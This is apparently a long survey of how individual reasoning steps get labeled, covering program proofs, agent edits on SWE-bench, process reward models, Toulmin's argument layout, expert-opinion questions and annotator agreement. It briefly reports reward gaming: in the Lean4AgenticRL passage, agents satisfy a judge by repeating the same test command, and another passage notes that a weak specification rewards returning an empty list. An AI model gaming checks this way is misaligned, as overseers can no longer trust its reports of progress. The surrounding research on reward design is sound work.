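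The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here the invariant is that if the target is in the array, it lies in the range from low to high. This holds at the start because the range covers the whole array. If the entry at mid is too small, every earlier entry is too, so moving low past mid cannot discard the target. The range shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end, and an empty range means the target is absent.

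The argument needs mid to lie inside the range, which calls for the triple

{0 ≤ low ≤ high} mid := (low + high)/2 {low ≤ mid ≤ high}

with the division rounded down. For ordinary integers this is easy to prove, because low + high lies between 2 × low and 2 × high.

Java's standard integers have 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A search confined to part of a very large array could start with low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000. Their sum should be 3,500,000,000, but Java wraps it around by subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296, and gets −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648. No array has a negative position, so the program crashes. Computing low + (high − low)/2 instead gives the correct midpoint, 1,750,000,000, without forming the large sum.

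Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recounts that Jon Bentley proved and tested the binary search in his textbook *Programming Pearls* without noticing this bug. The book described the faulty line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down. Joshua Bloch had written the same line for Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The bug appears only in arrays of roughly a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book. His proof assumed integers without a size limit, and no test that was practical at the time would have exposed the bug.

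*A survey of binary search* reports that programmers have since argued over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. A triple makes the choice explicit. If the precondition also requires low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647, the line is correct, and the fault lies with any code that runs it on values with a larger sum. Correctness also depends on the language. In 2008 Bloch had to correct one of the article's repairs because the 1999 C standard does not define the result when the sum of two signed integers overflows. As with the floating-point logarithm, an annotator needs to know the permitted inputs and the machine's arithmetic before labeling the line.

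### Edits that break a program on the way to a fix

Suppose two bank accounts, A and B, hold 300 dollars in total, and a program moves 50 dollars from A to B by subtracting 50 from A and then adding 50 to B. Between the two steps the total is 250, when it should be 300. The subtraction still satisfies its own Hoare triple, {A + B = 300} A := A − 50 {A + B = 250}, and the addition restores the total. Similarly, a loop invariant must hold at the end of each pass but may fail in the middle of one.

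Programmers also break programs temporarily while editing them. If a function needs an extra input, a programmer may change the function first and then the places that call it. After the first edit, the program may not compile. Labeling each edit by whether the program works afterward would penalize that first edit and reward an agent for undoing it.

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how often agents produce wrong versions of the code before a correct one. They saved the agent's changes after every step on SWE-bench tasks, in which agents fix reported problems in real repositories, and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. In 38% to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, depending on the model and the benchmark, the first edit to the source code was already correct. The rest passed through at least one wrong version. *Dissecting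 model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) similarly found that most runs went through several incomplete states before reaching a solution.

Agents also broke code that already worked. In the most extreme setting Cim and colleagues studied, 31% of the runs that reached a correct version later broke and restored it, while 8% broke it and never recovered. Tests run at the moment of the break would give both groups the same label. Many of the temporary breaks may still have been needless detours. To tell a detour from a necessary intermediate edit, an annotator has to know what the agent was trying to do.

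In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) tested every solution that agents wrote in 2,000 runs and labeled each change by its effect on the tests, for example as "improved", "regressed" or "broke". In one run, a Gemma model wrote a program that passed every test, then tried to optimize it in case it was too slow. The new version failed every test. The model repaired it, damaged it again and submitted broken code. Concern about speed is often sensible, but this run was clearly a detour because the prompt specified that only the supplied tests mattered.

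### Three ways to label a step

Developers can label a step by running tests, checking a contract (a precondition and postcondition for each stage of the work) or asking a person whether the action was reasonable. The three methods can give the same step different labels.

| Step | Tests | Contract | Judged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty midpoint line, tested on small arrays | Pass | Fail, if the contract covers every array Java allows | Probably reasonable |
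| The first of thirteen edits that add an input to a function | Fail | Pass, if the contract covers only that function | Reasonable |
| Opening a plausible file that turns out to be irrelevant | No change | Usually no verdict | Reasonable or neutral |

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) labeled each function separately in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*. A language model split known correct programs into functions and wrote tests for each function. The team kept only the tests that the correct version passed. The model in training then wrote its own versions of the functions. To label one, the team swapped it into the otherwise unchanged correct program and ran that function's tests.

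A repair experiment tested whether the negative labels matched the real faults. In failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, replacing the failing functions with correct ones repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of passing functions repaired only 1.2%, and replacing randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%. In the quarter of programs that stayed broken, some of the fault presumably lay in functions whose tests were too weak or missing, or in how the parts fitted together.

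Training on these labels brought small gains. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved 19 of the 148 hard problems (12.8%) in BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, compared with 17 (11.5%) after training only on whether whole programs passed. The difference is only two problems, but the advantage persisted when the team repeated the training with different random seeds.

Nechnech and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as the judge instead of the tests. It rejected 94.1% of the functions that failed the tests but accepted only 52.2% of those that passed. Some of the passing functions it rejected may have had faults that the tests missed. However, the tests caught 92.6% of deliberately altered functions, and models trained on the judge's labels performed worse, so the judge was probably too strict.

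Tests can only check code that runs, and an unfinished function usually doesn't. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore had a model complete each unfinished program up to 20 times. If any completion passed all the tests, they labeled the existing lines correct. They used binary search to find where the labels should change. In a five-line program, if some completion of the first three lines passed but no completion of the first four did, they labeled lines 1 to 3 correct and lines 4 and 5 incorrect.

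This label records whether the model can still succeed. A wrong line may get a positive label because a later line can overwrite its result. A correct but difficult beginning may get a negative label because the model fails to finish it in 20 attempts.

**Contracts.** *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) applies preconditions and postconditions to an agent's work. The agent writes a plan for the task, with stages such as finding the cause, repairing it and checking the repair. A language model turns the plan into formal conditions and assigns each action to a stage. Programs in Python or the proof language Lean check the conditions that a computer can decide, and a language model judges those that depend on meaning. A stage gets +1 if its postcondition holds at the end and −1 if it doesn't.

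The agents soon learned to exploit the judged conditions. If a condition required repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. The team therefore added fixed penalties for repeated and empty commands. In a short training run with these penalties, the agent solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of Python repository tasks, compared with 49.4% without them. Without the penalties, repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the untrained model's level.

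Wang and colleagues also kept the stage labels from outweighing the final result. In the groups of runs where these labels counted, a failed stage in a solved task still received 0.5, while a successful stage in an unsolved task received −0.8. After full training, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 83.0% to 84.2%. Both gains are measured from the models' starting points, so they include the benefit of ordinary training on final results.

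Because the conditions come from the agent's own plan, meeting them may not solve the task. On one task, the share of successful stages rose during training from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7, then 5 of 6, and finally 5 of 5, when the agent solved the task. The rise may not reflect progress alone, because the plans also got shorter, and fewer or easier conditions can raise the share even if the agent doesn't improve.

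Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separates contracts that a program can check exhaustively from those that can only catch some errors. For a component that expands terms using a dictionary, a program can verify that every insertion comes from the dictionary, but not that the component chose the right term to expand.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja et al., 2025) is a benchmark with 485 tasks and 1,731 step labels for agents that use tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. Human annotators marked a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer" and incorrect if it was nonsensical, wrong or unreasonable. They labeled the agent's thought, choice of tool and tool input separately.

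Annotators had to correct each bad step before the agent could continue, so later steps built on the correction rather than on the error. They also judged each action before seeing its result, so a sensible search that found nothing could still count as correct.

Nath and colleagues then trained reward models on similar labels written by GPT-4o. Choosing among 30 attempts by a small Llama model, the best process reward model picked a correct one 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for a model trained on outcomes. How the step scores were combined mattered even more. On attempts by a fine-tuned version of the Llama model, ranking each attempt by its highest step score gave 60.25%, while multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues had done for mathematics, gave 23.06%. An agent can recover from a bad search, whereas a single false step can ruin a proof. The highest-scoring steps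 also tended to come late in the attempt, so the highest score probably reflected whether the attempt succeeded as well as whether its steps were reasonable.

A second scheme gives exploration its own label. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 labels for steps taken by tool-using agents, with +1 for useful steps, 0 for neutral ones and −1 for harmful ones. Opening a valid web address that returns an error, for example, counts as neutral. After a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an independent task. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. They were guided by official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which may have raised their agreement. However, the final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time.

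Knowing how an attempt ended can distort judgments of its individual steps. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 attempts to find the files relevant to a reported problem. Language-model judges shifted the blame toward the end of an attempt when they could see the later steps. The team also tried to measure the effect of individual steps by replaying attempts from intermediate points, but the effects were too weak to locate at an affordable cost. They note that annotators may consistently call a step defective even though it has no identifiable effect on the result. Such a label can still be useful, since careless work can succeed by luck, but it measures the quality of the action and gives little information about its effect.

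### Wrong programs that pass

Dai and colleagues justified their use of tests by arguing that incorrect code is unlikely to pass several of them. Results for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, suggest that this is too optimistic. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same problems. In experiments by Nechnech and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct passed 79.9% of the problems with the original tests and 71.3% with the extended ones. Of the 131 programs that passed the original tests, 14, or about one in nine, failed the extended ones.

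Function tests revealed a similar problem in the training data. Each of the three training sets contained between 1,194 and 1,428 conflicts in which a program passed its tests but one of its functions failed. Some of these functions probably mishandled inputs that the program's own tests never produced. Discarding the conflicts removed the entire gain on the hard BigCodeBench problems, which suggests that many of the negative labels recorded real faults. Others may reflect a stricter specification for the function than the program needed.

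A single failed test is enough to reject a program, but passing tests shows only that the program works on the inputs tried. A quiz in Communications of the ACM illustrates the difference with several versions of binary search. Readers could reject each of the early versions by finding one input on which it failed, but for the sixth they had to argue that it was correct.

### Can people trust a proof nobody reads?

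In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs of program correctness would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. They thought mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Hardly anyone would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. Programs also change constantly, and even a small change may require a new proof.

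De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that having a computer check a proof nobody wants to read should inspire much confidence, since the checking software could itself contain errors. In their story, a programmer submits a 300-line program and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They also argued that people's needs start out informal, so the step from those needs to a formal specification must be informal too, and no proof can cover it.

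Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs of programs, objected in a letter to the same journal that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election cannot settle the matter. He was right about validity in principle, but De Millo and colleagues were mainly concerned with validity in practice. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer criticized their reliance on social acceptance, but he also raised the problem that a proof concerns an abstract program while users depend on a physical machine. The midpoint bug is a mild example of this problem, because a proof based on 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed it, whereas no proof about the code could rule out a faulty memory chip.

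Later evidence partly countered the 1979 paper's argument. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on random programs. They found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers, but in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. The proof prevented errors without anyone having to read all of it, although specialists had spent years writing it.

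AI reduces the effort that formal verification takes. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean. By 2026, as Wang and colleagues note, formal verifiers routinely supplied training signals for models that write verified code. A model can also write a new proof when the program changes, which weakens the objection about maintenance. The length of a proof matters less if people only need to read the specification and trust a small checking program.

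The specification still needs careful reading. Suppose it requires a sorting function to return a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without this requirement, training a model to get proofs accepted would reward it for returning the empty list, and every step of its proof would deserve a positive label.

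## Informal argument

People who argue informally, whether in conversation, in court, in hospitals or about public policy, rarely have anything like a program's tests or a proof checker's rules. Most of their steps are not deductive, because the premises could be true and the conclusion false. "The forecast is for heavy rain, so take an umbrella" is good advice even though forecasts are sometimes wrong. An annotator who accepted only deductive steps would have to reject it, along with much of the reasoning doctors and judges depend on.

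### Missing premises and new information

Speakers usually leave some premises out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an example from a court case about dog fighting. A coordinator for the Humane Society supported a prison sentence for the organizer because the usual minor penalties would not deter enough. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premises that punishment should deter and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks punishment should aim at restitution can accept the coordinator's stated reason and still reject the conclusion.

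An annotator has to reconstruct the missing premises of an informal argument before judging a step. Logicians often apply the principle of charity, choosing the reading that makes the argument most credible. Two charitable annotators may still supply different premises, and a very charitable one may label a better argument than the speaker gave.

Many informal steps are also defeasible, meaning that new information can defeat them without showing that any premise was false. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026), which trains language models in medical reasoning, gives the example of a patient whose windpipe has shifted to one side. This suggests a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on a lung. But tapping the chest produces a dull sound, whereas trapped air would sound hollow, so the better diagnosis is blood around the lung. The first diagnosis was reasonable on the evidence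 at the time, and the windpipe really had shifted. New information cannot defeat a valid deduction in this way, because its conclusion still follows when premises are added.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a step, as Walton (2014) explains in *On a Razor's Edge*. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutter is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the object undercuts that reason, though the object may still be red. A label of "incorrect" would not distinguish this case from one in which the object turned out to be white.

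### Toulmin's model

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way to lay out arguments of this kind. He derived the layout's parts from a conversation in which someone defends a claim against a questioner, as Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the model. His example, which Aberdein (2018) quotes in *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*, concerns the nationality of a man called Harry.

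| Part | What it supplies | Harry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Harry is British |
| Data | The facts behind it | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant | The general rule that licenses the move | Anyone born in Bermuda will generally be British |
| Backing | The reason to accept the rule | Various statutes |
| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | The exceptions | Unless his parents were aliens, or he has become an American |

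An annotator can use this layout to record where a step goes wrong. Harry's birth certificate may be forged, the statutes may have changed, or one of the exceptions may apply. Leaving out "presumably" would also be a fault, even if Harry turned out to be British.

Toulmin argued that standards of argument depend on the field, mainly because the backing for warrants does. A warrant may rest on a statute in law, on a system of classification in biology, or on census figures in social science. According to *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* (2002), Toulmin held that little besides the basic pattern of data, warrant and claim stays the same across fields. Words such as "cannot" keep their force, but the criteria for using them change from field to field. For example, "you cannot divide by zero" and "you cannot smoke here" both rule something out, but on different grounds.

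Critics replied that this view leads to relativism. If each field sets its own standards, outsiders seem to have no basis for objecting to any of them, and astrologers could declare their own arguments sound. *Purpose, Argument Fields, And Theoretical Justification* (2006) cites a different complaint, made by the communication scholar David Zarefsky in 1982, that theories of argument fields suffered from "conceptual fuzziness". Zarefsky nevertheless thought the concept of fields worth keeping. The fuzziness makes labeling harder because an argument about compulsory vaccination could belong to medicine, law or ethics, and the annotator's choice of field may determine the label.

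James Freeman, a contributor to Hitchcock and Verheij's collection, suggested classifying warrants by how people find out whether they are reliable. Some can be known without observation, while others depend on experience, institutional rules or values. The rule about Bermuda is institutional, so an annotator should consult the law. "People born under Leo are confident" is an empirical rule, so surveys can test it regardless of what astrologers think. This classification answers much of the charge of relativism, because the kind of check depends on the warrant rather than on a community's opinion. It works less well for warrants about values, such as the premise that punishment should deter. Bermejo-Luque, in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, also argues that the model does not necessarily lead to relativism. Toulmin was less troubled by the changing standards.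 In *Reasoning in Theory and Practice*, he wrote that people can only do the best they can now, and that later generations will move beyond their ideas.

The same argument can also fit the layout in incompatible ways. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem. Jesús Alcolea made the computer's reliability the warrant, so the whole theorem appeared to rest on technology. Aberdein instead used a warrant that people can check by hand, namely that every map must contain at least one of a certain set of arrangements of regions. In this version, a computer error is only an unlikely exception. An annotator working from Alcolea's layout would have more reason to doubt the main step.

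In a later article, *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, Aberdein defended the model by arguing that conflicting layouts usually reveal a real ambiguity or disagreement about the proof. That may hold for mathematicians, but annotators can also misapply the categories. Hitchcock and Verheij mention a report by James Klumpp that students of speech communication have great difficulty telling data from warrants.

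### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair offered a simpler test in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). The premises of a good argument must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the corresponding faults as a problematic premise, an irrelevant reason and a hasty conclusion.

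Suppose a city lowers its speed limit, road deaths fall from ten to eight the following year, and the mayor concludes that the new limit saved lives. The premise that deaths fell is acceptable if the figures come from police records, and it is relevant because slower traffic would probably cause fewer deaths. But it is not sufficient, so the mayor's conclusion is hasty, though it may be true. A city that averages ten road deaths a year would have eight or fewer in about one year in three by chance alone.

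The three criteria separate faults that a single label would merge, but they set no threshold for sufficiency. Evidence that is enough for a civil court, which requires a claim to be more likely than not, can be too little for a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A city council deciding whether to extend a cheap pilot might reasonably require less than either. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair reassessed the criteria after 30 years and concluded that they still had a place, but in much-modified roles.

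### Critical questions about an expert's opinion

Douglas Walton made the test more specific by giving different types of argument their own checklists. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical questions in computational models of legal argument*, list six questions for an argument that relies on an expert:

1. **Expertise:** How credible is the expert as a source?
2. **Field:** Is the expert a specialist in the relevant subject?
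3. **Opinion:** What did the expert actually assert that implies the conclusion?
4. **Trustworthiness:** Is the expert personally reliable?
5. **Consistency:** Do other experts agree?
6. **Evidence:** Does the expert's assertion rest on evidence?

Who bears the burden of proof depends on the question. Anyone who cites an expert assumes that the expert has relevant expertise, said something that supports the conclusion and had evidence for it. An opponent can therefore weaken the argument just by asking about these points, and whoever cited the expert must answer. An opponent who doubts the expert's honesty or claims that other experts disagree must produce evidence. An annotator following this scheme would reject a step that left a fair question about expertise unanswered, but would not reject one merely because the expert might be dishonest.

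### One argument under two rules

Walton and Gordon's example is a medical examiner who says that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. It becomes a four-step argument with the addition of two further conclusions:

1. The medical examiner testified that the tissue matches the suspect's DNA.
2. So the tissue matches the suspect's DNA.
3. So the test does not rule out the suspect as the source of the tissue.
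4. So the suspect committed the crime.

Suppose the trial record contains this testimony and shows that the examiner is an experienced DNA analyst who ran the test and submitted the results. There is no sign of bias, and no other expert has commented. The first rule requires each conclusion to be deducible from earlier steps and, like the rule in *Hard2Verify*, rejects any step that rests on an incorrect one. The second rule uses the critical questions.

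| Step | Deducible from earlier steps | Critical questions | After a second expert finds no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct: it is in the record | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Incorrect: examiners can be mistaken | Correct, provisionally | Unsettled |
| 3 | Incorrect: it rests on step 2 | Correct, provisionally | Unsettled |
| 4 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The labels on steps 2 and 3 change between the two rules. Under the deductive rule, step 2 fails because a true report of what the examiner said does not guarantee that the examiner was right. Under the critical questions, step 2 passes because the record contains answers to the questions about expertise, field, opinion and evidence, and nobody has given a reason to doubt the examiner on the remaining questions. Step 3 follows from step 2 by the meaning of a match, so its label depends entirely on step 2's.

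The critical questions are not simply more lenient, since step 4 fails under both rules. The examiner said nothing that implies guilt and has no special expertise on that question. Even the source of the tissue is uncertain, because if one person in a million has the same DNA profile, about ten people in a city of 10 million would match.

The last column shows the effect of new evidence. If a second expert repeats the test and finds no match, the consistency question needs an answer and the court can no longer take step 2 for granted, even though the text of the four steps is unchanged. A dataset of such labels would need to record what evidence the annotator had. Otherwise, a verifier would be trained on identical steps with conflicting labels.

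Some logicians would try to keep the deductive rule by adding a premise to step 2: "If the medical examiner reports a match, the tissue matches." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of natural language deductivism treat ordinary arguments this way. The inference then becomes valid, and all the uncertainty moves into the new premise. This can be useful because the annotator has to write down what the step assumes. But the annotator must still decide whether the premise is acceptable, which would mean asking much the same questions about the examiner. The label on the inference would carry almost no information, since any step can be made valid by adding a premise like this.

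Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, citing studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replied that people should question experts instead of deciding whether to trust them. This advice suits a patient talking to a doctor, but it doesn't help an annotator decide how much weight to give an answer. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* makes the related objection that much work on expert opinion, including Walton's critical questions, neglects research on how well experts perform. It proposes rebuilding the questions around that research and expressing them in terms of probability. Such evidence would help most with the question about expertise. Credentials in DNA analysis and political forecasting could both satisfy a checklist, but the first is probably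 a much better indicator of whether the expert is right.

### How often judges agree

Studies of argument quality have found only moderate agreement, even among experts. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017), Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 320 arguments from online debates on 15 aspects of quality, including acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Agreement on overall quality was no higher than about 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rating separate aspects gave the researchers more detail about each argument, but the experts agreed less on most of these aspects than on overall quality.

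For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2020), Shai Gretz and colleagues asked crowd workers whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument in a speech, whatever their own opinion on the topic. The team combined the answers into a score between 0 and 1, giving more weight to more reliable workers. A score of 0.6 keeps some information about disagreement that a majority label would discard. But an argument that everyone finds mediocre could get the same score as one that divides people with different standards.

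More recent figures come from question answering, where models search documents and reason about what they find. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) used the language model QwQ-32B to label 109,664 steps as good or bad. The instructions made "bad" the default, and a step had to make a verifiable contribution to be labeled good. A claim that was not in the retrieved documents counted as a hallucination, even if it was well known. Steps after a mistake were still labeled individually, since a model can recover from a failed search.

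To check the labels, Kim and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge a sample of 500 steps by the same criteria. It produced usable labels for 499 of them.

| Kind of step | Steps | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Searching | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. If p is the share of steps on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

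κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Two judges who each called half the steps good at random would agree about half the time. The figures in the table imply that chance agreement, c, is close to 0.5 in every row. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.82 for answer steps and (0.56 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.12 for reasoning steps. The two models agreed on 28 of the 50 reasoning steps, only three more than expected by chance.

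Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. Suppose two judges each mark 95 of 100 steps correct and agree on 92 of them. Chance would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. This matters when comparing domains because a dataset with few errors can have high raw agreement even if its judges rarely agree on which steps are wrong.

The gap between 0.82 and 0.12 is too large to be sampling error, but the lower figure is based on only 50 steps, and the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.4. Both judges were models, so the table does not show how well people agree with models or with each other. In a separate check, the research team labeled the steps of 50 complete solutions and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them, but they did not report a kappa or separate results for reasoning steps.

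Answer steps were probably easier to label partly because the labeling prompt included the correct final answer. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjectivity of whether a passage adds "new useful information", which requires judging progress as well as justification. Under these instructions, a valid inference that repeats an earlier point should be marked bad, and two judges who agreed about its logic could still disagree about whether it was useful. The problem had little effect on this system because separate reasoning steps made up only 0.5% of its training labels, but most steps in a legal brief or policy essay are reasoning steps.

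### Criteria from medicine and law

Some developers ask narrower questions from a particular profession instead of asking generally whether a step is correct. FaithMed takes its questions from evidence-based medicine, in which clinicians combine research evidence with each patient's circumstances. Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians to write yes-or-no criteria under five headings and applied each heading only to the steps where it was relevant.

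| Heading | Where it applies | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | First step | Does the model narrow the problem to a specific question? |
| Acquire | Searches | Does the query keep details that could change the answer, such as the patient's age group? |
| Appraise | Steps that follow retrieved evidence | Do the cited passages support the claims? |
| Apply | Steps that follow retrieved evidence | Does the evidence fit this patient? |
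| Assess | Final answer | Does the model admit uncertainty when the evidence is weak? |

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a 12-year-old with leprosy has four numb patches of skin. A model trained with FaithMed retrieves a passage that puts the threshold for the more severe form at six patches, so it classifies the case as the milder form and selects two drugs. An untrained model's output mentions that there are only four patches but still recommends the three-drug treatment for adults with the severe form. Zhang and colleagues present the trained model's answer as a good application of evidence, and it does follow from the retrieved passages. However, the backing, in Toulmin's terms, has changed, because the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms since 2018, with a shorter course for the milder one. A step can therefore meet the criteria for using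 evidence and still lead to an outdated treatment if the search returns old guidance.

The team began with 26 criteria and tested them on 300 model responses. They merged criteria that gave nearly the same results, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed those that almost all or almost no responses met. A medical expert reviewed the remaining 15. This procedure suits training, since a criterion that every response meets cannot help a model improve. It is less suitable for defining good medical reasoning, because it could remove an essential requirement that current models already satisfy.

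FaithMed added the step scores to a reward for the correct final answer. A 4-billion-parameter model then answered 61.2% of questions correctly across seven medical benchmarks, compared with 56.5% when the reward depended only on the final answer. A single reasoning score for each whole response raised accuracy to just 56.8%, so most of the benefit came from matching criteria to individual steps.

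The model's scores ranged from 90.4 out of 100 under the Ask heading to 19.1 under Assess. The Assess score may be low partly because one of the criteria requires a response to name a tempting wrong hypothesis and then reject it, so a model that went straight to the right diagnosis would fail that criterion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

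Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, interpret the rules American courts use to admit expert evidence as a set of critical questions. Under the *Frye* decision of 1923, the main question was whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. Since the *Daubert* decision of 1993, federal judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review and how often it gives wrong results. An expert's conclusion could meet the older standard and fail the newer one.

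Legal theorists also disagree about how much evidence it takes to defeat a step. Walton and Gordon describe a case in which a man falls on a dark stairway and sues the building's owner. The owner replies that she had mailed him a letter warning that the lights were out. American law presumes that a properly addressed, stamped and posted letter arrives, but the man testifies that he checks his mail every day and never received the letter. Under one theory, any contrary evidence can defeat the presumption, so his testimony may be enough. Under another, he must show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive.

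Walton and Gordon compare two computer models of legal argument that set standards of proof differently. Bart Verheij's model has fixed standards for different kinds of premise, while Thomas Gordon's allows a separate standard for each issue and lets the parties argue about which one applies. An annotator labeling the step "so he received the letter" would need to know which standard the court had adopted, because the same testimony could defeat the step in Verheij's model but not in Gordon's.

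## How an annotator's background sets the standard

An annotator often has only a short instruction, such as to mark a step correct if it follows from the earlier ones, and interprets it according to habits learned in training. This would cause no trouble if everyone with the relevant training had the same habits, and many writers have assumed that mathematicians do. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, quote McKnight and colleagues, who wrote in 2000 that "all agree that something is either a proof or it isn't". Several researchers have since tested this assumption by showing the same text to many mathematicians.

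### One calculus proof and 109 readers

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument from undergraduate calculus meant to prove that ∫ x⁻¹ dx = ln x + c. According to Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, 29 (27%) judged the argument valid and 80 (73%) invalid. Those who rejected it gave three different reasons.

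The argument made substitutions and took limits. Sangwin (2010), in *Intriguing integrals*, explains the same formula with a derivation of this kind. The usual rule for integrating a power of x gives xᵏ⁺¹/(k+1) plus a constant, which is meaningless at k = −1 because it divides by zero. Sangwin chooses the constant so that the rule becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k+1), and then lets k approach −1:

1. Call this expression y and write n for 1/(k+1), so that y = n(x^(1/n) − 1).
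2. Rearrange to get x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ.
3. As k approaches −1, n grows without limit. Euler showed that (1 + y/n)ⁿ then tends to eʸ, so x = eʸ.
4. Therefore y = ln x.

The limit is correct. At x = 2 and k = −0.99 the expression is 0.6956, and ln 2 is 0.6931. But as a proof of the formula for the integral, these lines have at least two gaps. Euler's limit in step 3 is for a fixed y, whereas this y changes with n. The four steps also show only what the integrals of xᵏ approach. Getting the integral of x⁻¹ from that requires knowing that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

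A limit and an integral can't always be exchanged. A function with height n between 0 and 1/n, and height 0 everywhere else, has area 1 for every n, but its value at any fixed point is eventually 0. The exchange is safe for powers of x. If x is greater than 1 and k is just above −1, tᵏ and t⁻¹ differ by at most xᵏ⁺¹ − 1 for any t between 1 and x, and this bound shrinks to zero as k approaches −1.

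A specialist in analysis, who has seen such exchanges fail, would probably want that extra line, while someone who calculates with well-behaved functions every day may consider it too routine to write down. Inglis and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to judge the study's argument valid.

They also found that the mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because a reader who rejects a proof can point to a gap, while a reader who accepts one knows only that they haven't found any. The team then showed participants a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting the argument. Those who had accepted it usually kept their verdict, which suggests that they had not merely overlooked a problem they considered serious. Inglis and colleagues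 concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

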